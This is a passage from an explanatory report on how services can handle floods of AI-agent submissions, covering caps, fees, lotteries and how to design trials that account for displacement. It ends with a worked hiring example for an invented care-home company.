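Faster processing can't create more places when they are scarce. An employer with one job still needs a cap or a fee to reduce wasted applications, and a clinic with 100 appointments needs a fair way to allocate them. A cap or fee is also necessary when one step can't keep up with the others. If AI can interview 1,000 people a week but recruiters can review only 300 interviews, the backlog grows by 700 a week until the firm hires more reviewers or interviews fewer people.

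## Choosing a measure and testing it

Whoever runs a channel needs to know what has gone wrong before choosing a measure. For example, a small booking fee won't stop a race for restaurant tables, and a lottery won't help a court that has to read every filing.

### Finding the main failure

The channel's own records usually show the type of failure. When volume is the problem, cases wait longer or go unread. When submissions have become less informative, staff read them and still can't tell which are good. In a race, places go within seconds to the first to arrive. When agents make identical choices, some slots overflow while others stay empty, even if there are enough places in total.

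A channel can receive too many messages to read and also have messages that no longer help the reader choose, so the operator should find out which problem would remain if it fixed the other. For example, an employer could have its staff read every application for a few job adverts. If they pick much better people than usual, volume was the main problem. If they don't, the applications have probably stopped being informative, and hiring more readers would waste money.

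### Checking the extra submissions

Reviewers can then judge random samples from before and after the rise to see how many submissions are valid. Samples of 100 are usually enough to detect a fall in the valid share from 40% to 20%. Reliably detecting a fall from 40% to 33% takes about 740 submissions from each period. An office that can't review that many should assume the extra submissions are valid if wrongly turning people away would do serious harm.

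### Choosing the mildest measure that works

Before comparing how well the measures work, the operator should rule out any that the law forbids, such as fees for welfare applications in many jurisdictions. It should also rule out those that would shut out people with good claims. To find these, it can take 50 people whose complaints succeeded last year and count how many each measure would have stopped. If a cap of three complaints would have stopped six of them, the cap is too tight or needs exceptions. Past records don't include people who never managed to complain, so the operator should also ask advice services that help such people.

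Of the remaining measures, the best choice is the one that asks least of people with valid submissions while still addressing the main failure:

| Main failure | Try first | If that isn't enough | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many submissions, mostly valid | Shorter forms, automatic payments, more staff | Priority for urgent cases, a generous cap on repeat use | Fees |
| Too many submissions, mostly invalid or repeated | Status pages, clear rules on who qualifies | A cap, or a free allowance followed by a charge | Computing puzzles |
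| Submissions no longer informative | Questions about facts that staff can check, preference signals | Supervised interviews or work tests | More staff to read letters |
| Speed decides who gets a place | A draw with names and one entry each | A joint draw across providers, or an auction where ability to pay may decide | A faster website |
| Agents choose the same option | Live capacity figures, options in random order | Ranked choices and a lottery | A cap per person |

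The operator should set a review date before the measure starts and write down what result would end it. Three months may be enough for a booking page, while a court whose cases take a year needs longer. The measure should lapse on that date unless somebody decides to renew it, because an office that relies on income from a fee may be reluctant to give it up. The operator should review the measure sooner if the agents people use change in a major way.

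### Why an ordinary trial misleads

An ordinary trial gives a tool to some people and not to others, so it measures only how much better the users do than everyone else, as the earlier example of a writing tool for job applicants showed.

Suppose 1,000 people seek 100 places and a researcher gives agents to 500 of the people. If those 500 take 80 of the places, their success rate is 16%, compared with 4% for the rest. Agents appear to quadruple a person's chances, but the channel still serves only 100 people.

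*Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) explains the error. People with the tool face less competition than they would if everyone had it, and people without it face more than they would if nobody had it. Both effects exaggerate the benefit. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites studies in which the error was as large as the true effect.

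Surveys that compare users with non-users are even weaker evidence. The headline claim of ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer* is based on the job board's own survey from early 2026. In it, 92% of job seekers with graduate degrees used AI in their search, compared with 60% of high school graduates, so AI users might have received more offers even without AI. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the extra offers could otherwise have gone to other applicants.

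A trial can also make a useful measure look harmful. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 job seekers and 1,000 vacancies, everyone's agent sends 200 applications. If a job board caps a random half of the job seekers at ten applications, each of them can expect about 0.1 offers, while everyone else can expect 1.9. But if the board capped everybody, each person could still expect one offer, and employers would have a twentieth as many applications to read.

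#### Assigning places instead of people

One remedy is to randomize the scarcer side of the market. In the example with 100 places, the researcher could pick 50 at random to open to agents and keep the other 50 for people who book by hand. All 100 would fill, so the trial would correctly find no change in the number of people served.

*One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) shows that assigning the smaller side generally reduces the error when one side is much smaller than the other. With 1,000 people and 100 places, assigning people gives a larger sample, but it adds less information than its size suggests, because 100 places can produce at most 100 bookings whichever side the researcher assigns. The model covers first-come bookings in which a place goes to anyone who asks for it, so it fits a restaurant better than an employer.

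### Assigning whole markets

A trial can avoid much of the problem by introducing the tool in some towns and not in others. If it also varies the share of people who get the tool in each of those towns, it can show who loses out when the tool's users succeed.

This design follows a French experiment by Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* The programme offered intensive job counselling to graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies provided the counselling and earned most of their fee only if the person found a lasting job and kept it.

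The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible people to be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose at random which people in each area would receive the offer. The main results cover 11,806 people who were not working when the experiment began.

After eight months, people the programme had offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than others in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without the programme. Compared with areas without the programme, the offer of counselling therefore made a person only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, a difference that could be due to chance.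 By twelve months, even the advantage over others in the same areas had disappeared.

Only 35% of the people who received an offer enrolled, so the effect on participants was larger than the average effect of an offer. Compared with untouched areas, the counselling led to 36 more long-term jobs among every 1,000 participants. But there were about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 participants, and a loss of 2.1 points among them means 48 missed out on a job. Crépon and colleagues caution against taking the net loss of 12 jobs literally, because the margin of error includes zero. Without the untouched areas, they would have credited the programme with 57 jobs per 1,000 participants.

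The 2.1-point loss is only marginally significant. The researchers found clear displacement among men but not among women, and could not fully explain the difference. Displacement was worst where jobs were scarcest. J-PAL, a research network that summarised the study, reports a 7.7-point loss among untreated people in very competitive job markets.

The researchers also could not show that displacement grew with the share of people treated. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the treated share of graduates from 25% to 75% affected less than a tenth of all young job seekers. A trial of AI agents should therefore cover most of the people competing with one another, including those who would not qualify for the tool.

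#### Online advice and AI tools

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar design to a digital tool. The researchers showed some of Denmark's roughly 92,000 unemployment benefit recipients the number of vacancies in their field, suggestions for other occupations, or both. In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, it raised the working hours and earnings of those who got it by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. In regions where more than three-quarters received advice, those who got it did no better than those who didn't.

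In Denmark, the advice sent similar job seekers after the same jobs, so those who received it competed with one another, much like agents that all pick the same slot. Job seekers who did not receive it did not lose out. A pilot that gave the advice to a tenth of job seekers could have shown gains that would vanish once everyone had it. A trial therefore needs some areas where nearly everyone uses the tool.

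Crowding is not inevitable. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a trial of an AI system on Sweden's largest job board that recommended vacancies based on what people with similar interests had clicked on. The trial covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. The researchers assigned both at random and left some local markets out entirely. Recommendations raised employment by about 0.7%, with little sign of congestion. One possible reason is that each person received specific vacancies, whereas the Danish advice pointed people towards whole occupations. The gains were larger when the recommended vacancies were less popular. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) tested recommendations in France that aimed to maximise total employment rather than just give each person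 the most suitable match.

*AI Copilots in Real Estate* (Cong, Hui and Zhou, 2025) reports an experiment in Jinan, China, in which a property platform let estate agents in 34 neighbourhoods keep an AI assistant and switched it off in another 34 for about 11 months in 2019. The assistant suggested properties, replies to clients and price changes. The share of homes that sold within three months was about 11 percentage points higher with the assistant, up from 52.7%. But separate data from 18 other cities showed no significant change in total sales, so the assistant may mainly have sped up sales. Some buyers may also have switched from one neighbourhood to another, which would exaggerate the gain. The experiment did not vary the share of agents with access, and the assistant was less capable than today's language models.

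### Switching the measure on and off

When a channel has only one market, its operator can compare periods of time. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes trials that put the whole system under one rule, then another, so people under different rules don't compete at the same moment. Strict alternation is risky because it can line up with other patterns. If a clinic used a lottery every Monday and first-come booking every Tuesday, it couldn't separate the lottery's effect from the usual difference between Mondays and Tuesdays. It should choose the order, or the length of each period, at random.

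The effects of one period can also carry over into the next. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) examines how the length of the periods and the number of observations dropped after each switch affect what a trial can detect. If a backlog takes three days to clear, a complaints office could use two-week periods and ignore the first three days of each. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

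Testing a fee by switching it on and off works badly when people can see it coming. If a job board charges in some weeks and not others, applicants will wait for a free week, and the fee will seem to deter far more applications than a permanent one would. A board that covers several towns should instead assign fees by town. If its users can't be divided by town, it could group those who tend to deal with one another, then charge some groups and not others. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced spillover by 56% in a one-week trial on a job marketplace.

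### What to record

The main outcome to measure at a service line or public office is the number of valid cases it handles on time. A fee could halve the average wait by driving away people with valid complaints, and this count would show the loss. The office also needs to audit a random sample of rejected cases.

For a job board or booking site, the quality of matches matters more than the number of submissions. Wiles and Horton, in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, gave some employers an AI-written first draft of a job advert. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they made no more matches than employers without the draft. The additional adverts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and job seekers wasted time on those adverts. Counting only adverts would therefore have made the tool look successful.

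A measure of what senders spend should include fees, lost deposits and time, for unsuccessful senders as well as successful ones. If 100 people each spend an hour on a test for one job, the person hired may think the hour was well spent, but the other 99 have spent 99 hours for nothing. An average taken from successful applicants alone would leave out those 99 hours.

People who stop submitting are the hardest to track because they don't appear in a list of applications. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers in which participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would do the matching. An operator can draw a sample of past users before the trial and later ask them whether they still use the channel and, if not, why. It can also contact people who start a form and abandon it, and compare those who leave by age,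 disability and income where the law allows it to collect those details.

### An employer's adverts, from diagnosis to decision

This example of how the steps fit together uses an invented company and illustrative figures. The company runs 24 care homes, employs 2,000 people and posts 240 adverts every six months, each for one job.

Applications per advert have risen from 60 to 240 in two years. Recruiters used to open 54 of the 60 and now open 84 of the 240. Reviewers judging random samples find that the share of applicants who meet the requirements has fallen from 30% to 15%. Each advert still attracts more qualified people, 36 instead of 18, so some of the extra applications are welcome. But recruiters now see only about 13 qualified people, down from 16, because they leave most applications unopened.

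The company has recruiters read every application for ten adverts. They find nearly all the qualified people, but those they choose for interview do no better on a work test than qualified people picked at random. The letters no longer help recruiters choose among qualified people, so reading more letters won't solve the main problem.

The law where the company operates forbids charging applicants. A cap of three applications per person would remove only 4% of applications, since few people apply more than three times. The company decides to replace the letter with questions about qualifications and shifts, because software can check the answers against certificates and rotas. It then draws 24 of the qualified applicants at random and gives each a 20-minute supervised test, in which they write a handover note about a resident's day.

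For the trial, the company sorts its homes into groups of three in similar towns. Within each group, one home keeps the old process, one uses the new process for half of its adverts, and one uses it for all of them. Six months of hiring produce these results:

| | Old process only | Mixed homes, old process | Mixed homes, new process | New process only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
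| Applications per advert | 240 | 260 | 140 | 160 |
| Qualified applicants per advert | 36 | 38 | 31 | 33 |
| Staff hours per hire | 13 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Hires doing well after six months | 60% | 55% | 75% | 70% |

In the mixed homes, the new process appears to raise the share of good hires by 20 points. Some of that gain comes from hiring good people who would otherwise have taken another job at the same home. The difference between homes that used only the new process and homes that used only the old one is 10 points, which is a better estimate of what would happen if the company switched entirely to the new process.

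Even the 10-point improvement could be due to chance. With 80 hires in each group, the margin of error is about 15 points, and it would be wider if results varied a lot between homes. Reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 350 hires in each group. Many employers of this size could not answer the question alone in six months, but a job board or several employers together could.

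The company can be more confident about the time its staff save, which comes to 960 hours a year if every home switches. Applicants as a group spend about as long as before. If an application takes five minutes, 240 applications used to take 20 hours, while 160 applications and 24 tests now take about 21 hours. The 23 people who take the test and don't get the job now spend a larger share of that time.

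The homes that changed everything also received three fewer qualified applicants per advert. The company calls people who abandoned the form and learns that many couldn't take a test during working hours, so it adds evening sessions.

The company then extends the new process to 16 homes and keeps eight on the old one for another year. Counting the first trial, that should give it about 400 hires under the new process and 240 under the old, and narrow the margin of error to about eight points. It schedules the review in 18 months, when the last of those hires will have worked for six months. If hires under the new process are doing worse by then, the company will drop the test.
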